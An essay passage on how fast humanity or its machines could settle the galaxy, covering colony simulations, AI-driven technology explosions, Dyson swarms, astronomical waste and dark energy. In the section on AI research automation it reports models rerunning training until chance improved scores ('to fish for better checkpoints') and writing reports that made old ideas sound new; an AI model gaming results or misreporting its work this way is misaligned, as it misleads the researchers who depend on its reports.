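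### Letting the stars do the travelling

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues simulated a box of 10,000 usable star systems, scattered at random and drifting in random directions, with settlements at one end. Whenever a settled system had a ship ready, it sent the ship to the unsettled system within range that the ship could reach soonest. Each new colony then did the same. The researchers varied the time between launches, the density of usable systems and the speed of the ships, from 0.1 to 10 per cent of light speed.

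Where usable systems were plentiful, the front moved about as fast as the ships' speed and pauses allowed. If the stars stood still, scarcity would be a serious obstacle, because settlers could spread freely only if the fourth-nearest usable system was, on average, within range. Near the Sun, ships with a range of 10 light-years would need about 38 per cent of systems to be usable. If only one in ten were usable, ships would need a range of about 16 light-years.

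But stars near the Sun drift relative to one another at around 30 km/s, or 0.01 per cent of light speed. A colony with nothing in range can wait for a suitable star to come closer, while its own star carries it into new territory. When usable systems are rare, the settlement front moves with the fastest stars, at roughly 100 km/s. At that speed it crosses 100,000 light-years in 300 million years, which the paper treats as an upper limit on the crossing time, however slow the ships are.

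This estimate is extrapolated from boxes a few hundred light-years across, and real stars orbit the galaxy's centre instead of crossing it in straight lines. However, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright, Mullan and colleagues, 2014) reached a similar answer by treating colonies as a gas that mixes through the rotating galaxy. It assumed ships that travel at only 30 km/s, one launch per colony every 10,000 years, and no technical progress. Settlement still took no more than 100 million to a billion years.

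Settling the stars behind the front would not take long either, so a healthy expansion is limited by distance rather than by how fast colonies multiply. Going from one settled system to 100 billion takes only about 36 doublings, so the galaxy would fill within 10 billion years unless each doubling took more than 270 million years. If the number of colonies doubled every 2,000 years, 36 doublings would take 72,000 years, less time than light needs to reach the far edge of the galaxy.

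### Colonies that die out

So far, every colony has lasted forever. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues also modelled colonies with limited lifetimes. They count a colony as dead once it can no longer launch ships, whether because of extinction, exhausted resources, environmental collapse or a permanent loss of interest. A dead colony's system becomes available for resettlement. In the long run, the share of usable systems with a living colony is:

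share settled = (colony lifetime − time between launches) ÷ (colony lifetime + travel time)

If colonies die before they can launch, the share falls to zero. The table applies the formula to hops of 1,000 years and launches every 1,000 years. Its last column gives the probability that a chain starting from a single colony dies out, which is the time between launches divided by a colony's lifetime. This is a standard result for populations that multiply and die at random.

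| Average colony lifetime (years) | Share of usable systems settled | Chance that a chain from one colony dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 33% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 67% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 82% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 1% |

Colonies that last 10,000 years fill most of the galaxy, so making them last ten times longer adds little. If they last less than about 2,000 years, the whole project could fail. The risk is highest in the early stages, but starting with several colonies would greatly reduce it. If ten colonies each began an independent chain of settlements with a 50 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of losing all ten chains would be about one in a thousand.

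In 117 further simulations, settlement sometimes survived where the averages implied that it should disappear. In one run, colonies lasted 125,000 years but averaged 210,000 years between launches. Clusters of settlements, surrounded by large empty regions, persisted because a few systems happened to lie close together and could resettle one another after each collapse. The researchers developed the idea to explain how Earth could remain unvisited in an inhabited galaxy, but it applies equally to a galaxy that humanity settles.

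Such gaps reduce the expected size of the future in proportion to the number of stars left empty. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) also predicts that colonies would become culturally isolated, but argues that this would not reduce the pressure to emigrate. Isolation could still discourage spending on starships, as Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues point out, because colonies so far apart could hardly trade or share a culture.

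### Whether a colony could build a starship

The weakest assumption on the slow path is that a few thousand people can build a spacefaring industry during a 1,000-year pause. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues cite Stephen Ashworth's estimate that a ship carrying 10,000 people at 5 per cent of light speed would need 6,900 zettajoules of energy, more than humanity would use in 10,000 years at the present rate. A civilization of 900 billion people spread across a planetary system might generate that much in six years. At 1 per cent of light speed, the same ship would need about a twenty-fifth as much energy, or three months of that civilization's output.

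A colony of 4,000 people that grew by 2 per cent a year would reach 900 billion in about 970 years, which is close to the assumed pause. At half a per cent a year, it would take about 3,900 years, and the front would reach the far edge in 37 million years instead of 15 million. Slow growth would delay settlement but not prevent it, if the colony survives its early centuries.

Those centuries might be very hard. Zach Weinersmith doubts that Mars could be self-sufficient because, he argues, making advanced microchips takes an economy of billions of people. The problem would be worse 10 light-years from Earth, where importing chips is impractical. Even growing at 2 per cent a year, a settlement of 4,000 people would take more than 600 years to reach a billion. Until then, the settlers would have to rely on spare parts, simpler electronics, or machines they had brought that could do the work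 of a much larger population. Usable planets could also be scarcer than they look. An alien biosphere might be incompatible with life from Earth, and making a barren planet habitable could take centuries, so building artificial habitats may be safer.

### How much automation the slow path needs

Machines would already be essential during the voyage. Hein and colleagues report a model in which a world ship with 99.99 per cent reliability must replace three components every second, or about 260,000 a day. For 85 per cent reliability, the ship must replace one every 20 seconds, or about 4,300 a day. A large crew might manage that by hand, but would have to accept a 15 per cent chance of disaster. They conclude that the ship needs an automated maintenance system run by advanced artificial intelligence. Earth could offer little help, since a message and its reply would take years.

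The machines would have to find faults, make parts and fit them reliably for centuries. This is demanding, but it requires far less than superintelligence. An embryo ship's machines would also have to build the first settlement and raise children in it.

Machines that capable might not need to carry people. In *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, Nicholson and Forgan (2013) simulated self-copying probes whose engines could push them no faster than Voyager 1. In the simulation, the probes visited 200,000 stars within about ten million years.

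## What a singularity would speed up

Engineers have not yet built the self-repairing ships and automated factories that the slow path needs. A singularity could supply them within decades.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a chain of events that would lead there. AI systems take over the work of improving AI, which sets off the intelligence explosion that Good described. They then speed up research in other fields, causing a technology explosion. Better robots build factories that make more robots, causing an industrial explosion, and eventually that industry moves into space.

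### AI that does AI research

Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. Forethought estimates that AI research effort, measured by the number of human researchers who could contribute as much, grows at least 25-fold a year. The estimate combines two trends. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Each year's computers could therefore run about 25 times as many equally capable AI workers as the previous year's could.

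Growth this fast would be hard to notice at first. Suppose AI did a thousandth as much research as people do. It would match them in a little over two years, and a year after that the combined research effort of people and AI would be 13 times what it was when they were equal. Forethought thinks AI will probably match human research effort within two decades, and that this could happen much sooner.

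The largest training runs for new AI models can grow by roughly another factor of 10,000 before they run short of electricity, probably within a decade. After that, progress would depend more on better software, some of which the AI systems would write themselves. If doubling the research effort more than doubles the software's performance, each improvement speeds up the next one; otherwise, progress gradually slows.

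Suppose the first doubling of performance takes a year. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would take about four and a half years if each took 20 per cent less time than the one before, but 26 years if each took 20 per cent more. Forethought gives roughly even odds that progress would accelerate. It also thinks there is plenty of room for improvement, since by one rough measure language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as people do.

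### From research to robots

Making technology advance ten times as fast takes much more than ten times the research, because the easiest discoveries come first and researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both, Forethought estimates that total research effort would have to grow 600-fold over ten years to fit a century of progress into that decade. Slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment would also hold AI researchers back, so Forethought raises the requirement to 10,000-fold.

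Even its conservative scenario easily passes that mark. In this scenario, training runs stop growing and software progress does not accelerate, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year once it matches human research effort, or about ten-million-fold over ten years.

Settling space would also take mines, factories and power stations. So far the supply of human labour has limited how fast industry can grow, because more machines need more people to run and repair them. Robots that could do nearly all skilled work would remove that limit. They could extract materials, make parts and assemble more robots, and each new factory would help build the next. Forethought estimates that industrial output could then double every few years, or even every few months. Solar farms in space would let this growth continue long after industry ran out of room on Earth.

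The step from research to robots is the least certain. In 2025 Forethought compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person". Alex Ellery, an engineer who works on self-copying machines, argues in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* that language models suit the human social world better than the physical one, because they do not learn by sensing and moving. He would combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning in machines that work in space. Forethought answers that AI could design the first capable robots and direct the people who build them, so the industrial explosion would start gradually.

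### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Thorstad argues that nobody has justified the growth assumptions behind predictions of a singularity, in which machine intelligence keeps accelerating until it is hundreds or thousands of times greater than ours. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence.

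Thorstad finds the best-known defences of the singularity hypothesis unconvincing. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines. His example was Alan Turing, who was only modestly more intelligent than an average person but could design a computer, while the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer. Bostrom suggested several ways to improve an AI system quickly, such as training it on the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that these would help but sees no reason to think they would lead to superintelligence.

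These criticisms are fair, but Forethought's argument does not require a machine a thousand times as intelligent as a person. A very large number of human-level AI researchers would be enough to cause the technology explosion it describes. Thorstad sets aside weaker economic claims of this kind, which he considers contentious but worth serious consideration.

Some of his objections apply to them as well. Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold. Forethought allows for this effect, which is one reason its estimate requires a 600-fold increase in effort for a tenfold increase in speed. At 25-fold growth a year, AI would make up for an 18-fold drop in about 11 months. However, part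 of that growth comes from research into cheaper ways of running models, and ideas for doing that could run out too.

Bottlenecks could also limit the speedup. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Thorstad uses this arithmetic to argue against an intelligence explosion, but a tenfold speedup would still fit a century of progress into a decade. Forethought adds that the average rate of progress matters more than the rate in the slowest field, and that AI researchers could plan each experiment very carefully. The point about averages is weaker for starships, because great progress in mathematics and biology would not launch a ship whose engine still needed 50 years of testing.

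Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has tended to produce only linear gains in tasks such as chess, Go and weather forecasting. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, yet few people would call them 33 million times as intelligent. This is a good reason to doubt that more computing power alone will produce godlike machines, but a weaker objection to a technology explosion, because the extra power could run more workers instead of more intelligent ones. He is surely right that physical limits would eventually end any explosion. Transistors are already only about ten atoms across, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.

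### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI has recently succeeded at some of the hardest problems in mathematics. Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof in October 2026 that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and a committee of outside experts accepted the proof in November. AI systems can also work alone for longer. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), the best models in 2022 succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person about 30 seconds, and by early 2026 they did so on tasks that would take about 12 hours.

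Research on AI itself is proving harder to automate. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Human researchers had recently published such a method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, but neither AI had seen it.

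Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their reports also made old ideas sound new. Two newer models did not match the human paper's results, even though they had probably read it during training. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is still far from automating its own research, although progress has been exceptionally fast.

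Mathematics may be a poor guide to AI research because a computer can check a proof, while an AI researcher has to decide which experiments are worth running and judge whether a small gain is real. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a newsletter article based on two case studies, finds that agents make progress where success is easy to verify but cannot yet handle open-ended research. Ordinary office work shows a similar gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

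AI speeds up the people who use it. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to speed up a program for training models. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with an older model, Opus 4.6. One small trial on one task cannot establish the general rate of progress. But in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also find fast improvement in the abilities that matter for AI research, and warn that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

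The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for "artificial general intelligence", defined as a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of 2039 or earlier and 75 per cent of 2065 or earlier. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

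Someone who held both of the median expert's views would put the overall chance at 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's advances, and such forecasts change quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks two well-known forecasters who moved their predicted dates later during 2025 and sooner again in early 2026.

Artificial general intelligence falls short of superintelligence, and the panel's definition leaves out physical work. Even so, these forecasts make the slow path, in which human engineers gradually spread outwards, a less natural expectation than it would have been a century ago. Thousands of years could pass without superintelligence only if progress in AI stalled, governments or companies deliberately halted it, or the remaining problems took far longer to solve than most experts expect.

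### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) set out to show that a highly automated civilization could reach other galaxies as well as the rest of this one. In what they call "exploratory engineering", they consider only machines that known physics allows and that future engineers could plausibly build. They expect people to learn to make machines that copy themselves and think, since living cells already do the first and brains the second. They also assume that machines can take over any task that people or existing machines can perform.

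The first project is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light. The raw material comes from Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in metal. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would provide almost four kilograms per square metre, which is ample for thin mirrors that focus sunlight onto engines or solar cells.

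The work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A third of the sunlight becomes usable energy, and a tenth of that energy goes into launching material into space. Half of the material is suitable for collectors, and robots need five years to make them and put them into orbit. The new collectors beam energy back to Mercury, so the robots can dig faster.

A rough calculation shows why the project would be quick. Mercury receives about nine kilowatts of sunlight per square metre, so one square kilometre of panels at one-third efficiency supplies three gigawatts. A tenth of that power can lift 33 kilograms of material off the planet each second, or about five million tonnes in five years. Half of that makes 670 square kilometres of collectors. If each square kilometre can build another 670 in five years, a complete swarm of 4 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres takes about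 six rounds, or 30 years. Armstrong and Sandberg's more careful model gives 31 years and 85 days, with most of the planet dismantled in the last four years.

They argue that the details hardly matter as long as the feedback loop works. On the rough calculation above, robots that built a tenth as much in each round would finish in about 45 years, and robots that built a thousandth as much would finish in under 400. But the project would fail if each new square kilometre needed more human workers, since people cannot multiply 670-fold in five years.

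Heat is a bigger problem than these figures suggest. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling the core but leave it out of their schedule. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If the robots did most of that work in four years and only 1 per cent as much energy leaked into the planet as heat, the surface would have to reach about 2,400 K to radiate it away, hot enough to melt rock. Spreading the work over 400 years would lower that to about 760 K, a little hotter than midday on Mercury now. The robots might avoid this, for example by carrying heat away with the material they launch, but a few centuries looks like a safer estimate than 31 years.

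### Launching the probes

A self-copying probe needs to carry only enough equipment to start an industry at its destination. Armstrong and Sandberg compare this equipment, the "replicator", to an acorn, which weighs about a gram and grows into an oak using sunlight and local material. They choose 30 grams for a replicator that must also move around an asteroid, extract minerals and carry an AI. Their upper bound is 500 tonnes, from Robert Freitas's 1980 design, which relied on much more conventional technology and would have taken 500 years to copy itself.

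The replicator also needs a rocket to slow down. A 30-gram replicator braking from half the speed of light with nuclear fission needs a probe of about 35 tonnes, more than a million times its own weight. Launching is easier because the swarm can power large electromagnetic guns that the probe doesn't have to carry. The table shows how long the swarm would have to devote all its power to launching probes at every galaxy within reach.

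| Braking method | Launch speed (share of light speed) | With 30-gram replicators | With 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 99% | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The last row applies only to very distant galaxies, where the expansion of the universe would slow the probe for free.

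The six hours in the title of Armstrong and Sandberg's paper therefore depend on a very light replicator, and 30 grams is hard to believe for a journey between galaxies. The probe has to aim at a galaxy whose position it can only predict, correct its course, and choose somewhere to land. Its electronics would have to survive billions of years of radiation, so it would probably need to carry a power source, spare material and tools for making new parts. If all this raised the replicator's mass to five tonnes, the fusion launches would take 114 years instead of six hours.

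Armstrong and Sandberg's treatment of dust is also optimistic. They assume that the probes fly without shields and that each has a cross-section of one square centimetre. Even if it were solid uranium, a 35-tonne probe would then be 18 kilometres long. The number of probes needed for one to arrive grows exponentially with the cross-section. On their figures, about 31 probes would be enough for the most distant galaxies at 99 per cent of light speed, but with a cross-section of ten square centimetres, hundreds of trillions would be needed. Probes travelling at such speeds would need good shielding, which would make them heavier still.

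None of this matters much within the Milky Way, where journeys are far shorter and probes can travel more slowly. The swarm could send one of the heavy, 500-tonne replicators to each of 100 billion stars at 10 per cent of light speed. With a fusion rocket for braking, each probe would weigh about 1,600 tonnes. Using the efficiencies that Armstrong and Sandberg assume, the swarm could launch them all with two weeks of its output. Sending a hundred to every star, in case most failed, would take less than four years.

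Launching on this scale would also remove the pauses that slow a settlement front. Armstrong and Sandberg propose sending probes to almost every star at once, so settlement would not have to wait for colonies to grow. At 10 per cent of light speed, a direct flight to the far edge of the galaxy takes 750,000 years. Ships travelling at the same speed in 10-light-year hops, with a 1,000-year pause after each, would take about 8 million years.

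### Keeping the collectors apart

A Dyson swarm is dangerous to itself. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculates how long one would last without guidance. Its collectors cannot all circle in the same direction, because they have to catch light that leaves the star at every angle, so their orbits cross at high speed. A typical collector in a swarm with completely random orbits would have its first collision after roughly:

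collision time ≈ orbital period ÷ (2π × share of the star's light that the swarm blocks)

For a full swarm, this gives about two months at Earth's distance from the Sun and two weeks at Mercury's. The destruction would go much faster than that, because every collision throws out fragments that smash other collectors. Lacki estimates that this chain reaction could reduce the swarm at Earth's distance to fragments in a little over two days. Around a small red dwarf, where a swarm has to sit much closer to the star, the same process might take ten minutes.

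Careful builders would plan the collectors' orbits, and Armstrong and Sandberg expect the collectors to steer around one another using their own energy. Lacki agrees that active control could keep a swarm going, but notes that only a limited number of orbits fit around a star without crossing, and that planets' gravity gradually disturbs them. According to Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025), Jupiter would wreck an untended swarm in the Solar System within several hundred thousand years. Robots could prevent this by collecting wreckage and making it into new collectors and replacement robots.

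A swarm would not have to last long to launch the probes. One that caught only 1 per cent of the Sun's light would last 100 times as long before collisions, and could still power the launches in 25 days, compared with six hours for a full swarm. Collisions are a more serious problem for a civilization that wants to live on a star's full output for billions of years, because the swarm around each star would need constant maintenance.

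### How much of this needs a singularity

Armstrong and Sandberg do not assume a singularity. They expect self-copying machines and AI to become available "over the next few millennia", and mention that NASA had designed a self-copying factory for the Moon by 1980. Their swarm and probes therefore fit a future without a singularity as well as one with it.

However, if machines can do any task, they can do AI research, which could start an intelligence explosion. A fully automated civilization might therefore stay on the slow path only if it chose to, or if Thorstad is right that returns to AI research diminish quickly.

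Settling the galaxy may not require full automation. *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (Barlow, 2012) describes a self-copying probe made up of robots that explore and mine, a slow assembler that makes components, and a large factory that the assembler gradually builds. The AI would have to answer difficult but narrow questions, such as what an asteroid contains and whether the robots can move it. It would not need human-level judgement, and Barlow suggests that its makers might prefer to limit its intelligence. He expects such machines within a few hundred years. They could explore the galaxy in about ten million years, travelling at 1 per cent of light speed in hops of up to 100 light-years.

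The two paths differ most clearly in how quickly industry grows. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much. Humanity's power use would have to double 44 times to match the Sun's output.

| Time for industry to double | Time to reach the Sun's full output |
|---|---|
| 35 years (2% growth a year) | 1,500 years |
| 10 years | 440 years |
| 3 years | 130 years |
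| 1 year | 44 years |
| 3 months | 11 years |

A civilization whose industry grew by a steady 2 per cent a year would thus build the same swarm about 1,500 years later than one whose industry doubled every year. Both would then have the same sunlight, launchers and speed limit, and their probes would need at least 750,000 years to cross the galaxy at 10 per cent of light speed. The delay would add about 0.2 per cent to the total time. It would matter only if the slower civilization stopped growing or died out during those 1,500 years.

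## What is lost by starting later or travelling slower

Even a civilization that is certain to survive loses something by delaying. Until somebody settles a star, its light goes unused, and the lives it could have supported don't happen. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many such lives there could have been. Waiting may also expose a civilization to more danger, but the loss from delay alone is easier to see if we assume the same chance of survival with and without a singularity.

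### Lives lost per second

Bostrom's count covers the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and has about 10¹³ stars. He supposes that the resources of one star could power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and that a human mind needs 10¹⁷ or fewer. Each star could then run 10²⁵ minds at once, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each mind lives for about a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer for each second of delay.

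His more cautious estimate assumes only 10 billion biological people per star. Each second of delay would still lose over ten trillion potential lives across the supercluster, including about 300 billion in the Milky Way, which has 100 billion stars.

Despite such figures, Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed. He reckons that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Suppose the settled supercluster lasts a billion years and supports 10⁴⁵ lives in that time. A century's delay then loses one ten-millionth of them. One percentage point of existential risk means an expected loss of 10⁴³ lives, as many as the supercluster supports in 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a 500-year delay is as bad as a one in two million chance of losing everything, and a 100,000-year delay is as bad as a one in 10,000 chance.

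EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that many writers use the phrase for the loss from never expanding, while Bostrom meant the loss from expanding late.

His exchange rate between risk and delay depends on counting future lives as much as present ones. If the value of a life fell by even 0.1 per cent for each year it lay in the future, reducing risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only ten years. Most moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting because it makes a person matter less for being born later.

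The rate also changes for someone who cares only about people alive today. Nearly all of them would be dead after a century's delay, so for them a galaxy settled that late would be no better than one never settled. Bostrom accepts that such a person must weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe. This is the only view on which a singularity's head start is worth a great deal in itself, provided the singularity also brings the means to keep present people alive long enough to benefit.

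Bostrom may also overstate how much energy delay wastes, because starlight is a small part of the energy in a star. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent. A civilization able to use that process could arrive late and still find most of its fuel. Nobody knows whether any civilization could use it, and the engineering looks formidable.

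### Moving progress forward or improving it permanently

The philosopher Toby Ord offers a more general way to compare an early start with other changes. Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, draws the future as a curve of how much value humanity achieves each year, so that the area under the curve is the total. An "advancement" slides the curve to the left, and humanity reaches every later stage a little sooner. A delay slides it to the right. If humanity's end date stays the same, for example because the stars burn out on their own schedule, then:

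gain from an advancement ≈ years advanced × (value per year at the end − value per year now)

This formula does not include the length of the future. Ord classes Bostrom's case as a temporary advancement, in which civilization reaches its full size sooner but the stars still fade at the same time. The gain then depends on the value per year at full size. Starting 100,000 years sooner adds 100,000 years of a settled galaxy, whether the galaxy stays settled for a million years or a trillion.

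The value of a permanent improvement grows with the length of the future. Making every future year 1 per cent better would raise the total value by 1 per cent, however long humanity lasted. If the future lasted a billion years and each year were equally valuable, that improvement would be worth as much as starting 10 million years sooner.

The formula changes if the end date moves too. Suppose civilization eventually invents something that destroys it. An advancement brings that invention forward along with everything else, so it only removes some years at today's level, while a delay adds them. Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that this makes the case for faster progress weak, because we know so little about how humanity will end.

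A singularity might be only an advancement, even if it makes all later progress run faster. Ord puts such changes in a separate class, "speed-ups", and gives the agricultural and industrial revolutions as examples, but he counts a speed-up that was going to happen anyway as only an advancement. People in at least five parts of the world invented farming independently, so the first farmers probably just brought it forward.

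The same test applies to Dyson swarms and fast probes. If people would eventually build them without superintelligence, a singularity that delivered them 1,500 years sooner would be an advancement. It would permanently change the future only if something, such as the settlers' values, turned out differently than it would have under slower development.

### When a late starter catches up

Baum and colleagues sketch four ways a civilization could grow, each with a second curve for a later start. In each case, both curves begin with exponential growth at the same rate.

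| How long growth continues | How this could happen in space | Effect of starting late |
|---|---|---|
| Forever | Expansion across the cosmos never slows | Always smaller |
| Up to a fixed size, which then holds | Settlers fill every habitable planet they can reach | Catches up completely |
| Up to a fixed date, then levels off | The remaining galaxies recede out of reach | Permanently smaller |
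| Up to a fixed date, then crashes | The cosmos becomes uninhabitable | Smaller when the crash comes |

A civilization that doubles in size every century and starts three centuries late is an eighth of the size it would otherwise have been. It eventually catches up in size only in the second row. Even then, the lives that people could have lived during those three centuries, which are the ones Bostrom counts, never happen.

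A settled galaxy would follow the second row for most of its history. Baum and colleagues expect an expanding civilization to fill any given region long before the region becomes uninhabitable. They think the fourth row, or something like it, is most likely for civilization as a whole, because the stars will eventually go out.

Over the longest distances, delay would matter much less than it appears to from the exponential curves. Once settlers are spreading outwards at a constant speed, the volume they hold grows only with the cube of time. After 30 billion years, a sphere that started growing 100,000 years late would have only 0.001 per cent less volume. If there is a fixed deadline, a late start is therefore serious only if the deadline falls while growth is still exponential.

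### The reachable universe

The expansion of space sets a deadline for travel to galaxies outside the Local Group. Gravity holds the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies together in this group, so expansion does not pull them apart, but galaxies outside it are receding. In the standard model of cosmology, distances between such groups will eventually double every 12 billion years.

Light that leaves Earth today can eventually reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light-years. Ord calls the region within that distance the "affectable universe". It is the reachable universe for a traveller at the speed of light, and it contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those astronomers can observe.

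Light that leaves a year later has a boundary about one light-year closer. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the share lost is:

share lost per year ≈ 3 × 1 light-year ÷ 16.5 billion light-years ≈ 1 in 5.5 billion

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. The table applies his rate to the two delays Karnofsky considered and to Bostrom's delay of 10 million years. The Milky Way figures assume that settlement would last a billion years without a delay, and that a delay would not change when it ends.

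| Delay | Stars in the Milky Way put out of reach | Share of the Milky Way's settled time lost | Other galaxies put out of reach | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 years | None | 0.00005% | 1,500 | 0.00001% |
| 100,000 years | None | 0.01% | 300,000 | 0.002% |
| 10 million years | None | 1% | 30 million | 0.2% |

The losses are enormous in absolute terms but tiny as a share of the total. In *The precipice* (2020), Ord argues that they do not justify a "grand strategy of haste", because what matters is the proportion of humanity's potential lost each year. Whether proportion is the right measure depends on one's ethics. A lost galaxy could have held just as many lives whether or not 20 billion others remain. But anyone comparing two whole futures has to compare their totals, and losing 1,500 galaxies hardly changes a total of 20 billion.

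If a settlement lasts less than 5 billion years, delay removes a larger share of its settled time than of the galaxies it could reach. For a settlement that would have lasted a billion years, each year of delay removes a billionth of its settled time, five times the share of galaxies that the expansion of the universe carries out of reach. If the Milky Way stayed inhabited for 100 trillion years, until the last stars went out, a delay of 10 million years would remove only 0.00001 per cent of its settled time.

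Waiting a billion years would cut off about a fifth of the universe reachable today, and waiting 10 billion years would cut off about four-fifths. After roughly 150 billion years, only the Local Group would still be reachable.

### If dark energy is changing

These figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Recent measurements have cast some doubt on that. Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number called w, its pressure divided by its energy density, and constant dark energy has a w of exactly −1. Ord explains how other values would change the picture:

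- **Between −1 and −1/3:** expansion still accelerates, only a finite number of galaxies are ever reachable, and his results stay roughly the same.
- **Above −1/3:** there is no limit to how many galaxies a patient traveller could reach.
- **Below −1:** expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms in a "Big Rip".

The main evidence that dark energy may be changing comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025) reports that the galaxy map alone shows only a weak preference for changing dark energy, at 1.7 sigma. When the map is combined with data from the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe, the preference rises to 3.1 sigma. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a mismatch that large about once in 500 tries.

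Exploding stars provide another measure of distance, but the strength of the evidence that dark energy changes over time depends on which catalogue of these stars researchers add. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) gives a range from 2.8 to 4.2 sigma. Chance alone would produce a result at least that strong about one time in 200 at the low end and one in 37,000 at the high end. Physicists usually require 5 sigma before they claim a discovery.

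This year's results have mostly strengthened the case. *Dark Energy Survey* (2026) finds a preference of 3.7 sigma using DESI's first data release, and 3.8 after adding galaxy measurements that do not overlap with DESI's. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026), the final results of the Dark Energy Survey, a 20-year survey of galaxies, do not quite fit the standard model either. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reports further support from a catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars. There is less support for the bolder claim that expansion has already stopped accelerating. Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, describes astronomers' relief that it has not.

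If dark energy is changing, the reachable universe is probably larger than Ord calculated. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) gives a best-fit value for w today of about −0.84 when the data include one catalogue of exploding stars, which is well within the range where Ord's results roughly hold. Without the exploding stars, the best fit is −0.42 ± 0.21, which is close to the −1/3 threshold.

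In both fits w was below −1 in the past and has been rising. The fits use a simple formula in which w changes in a straight line as the universe grows:

w = w₀ + wₐ × (1 − size of the universe relative to today)

With w₀ = −0.84 and wₐ = −0.62, w would pass −1/3 in roughly 10 billion years, when distances between galaxies are about 1.8 times today's. Dark energy would then fade, and the limit on travel would disappear. But the formula only summarizes observations of the past, and nobody has good grounds for trusting it that far ahead.

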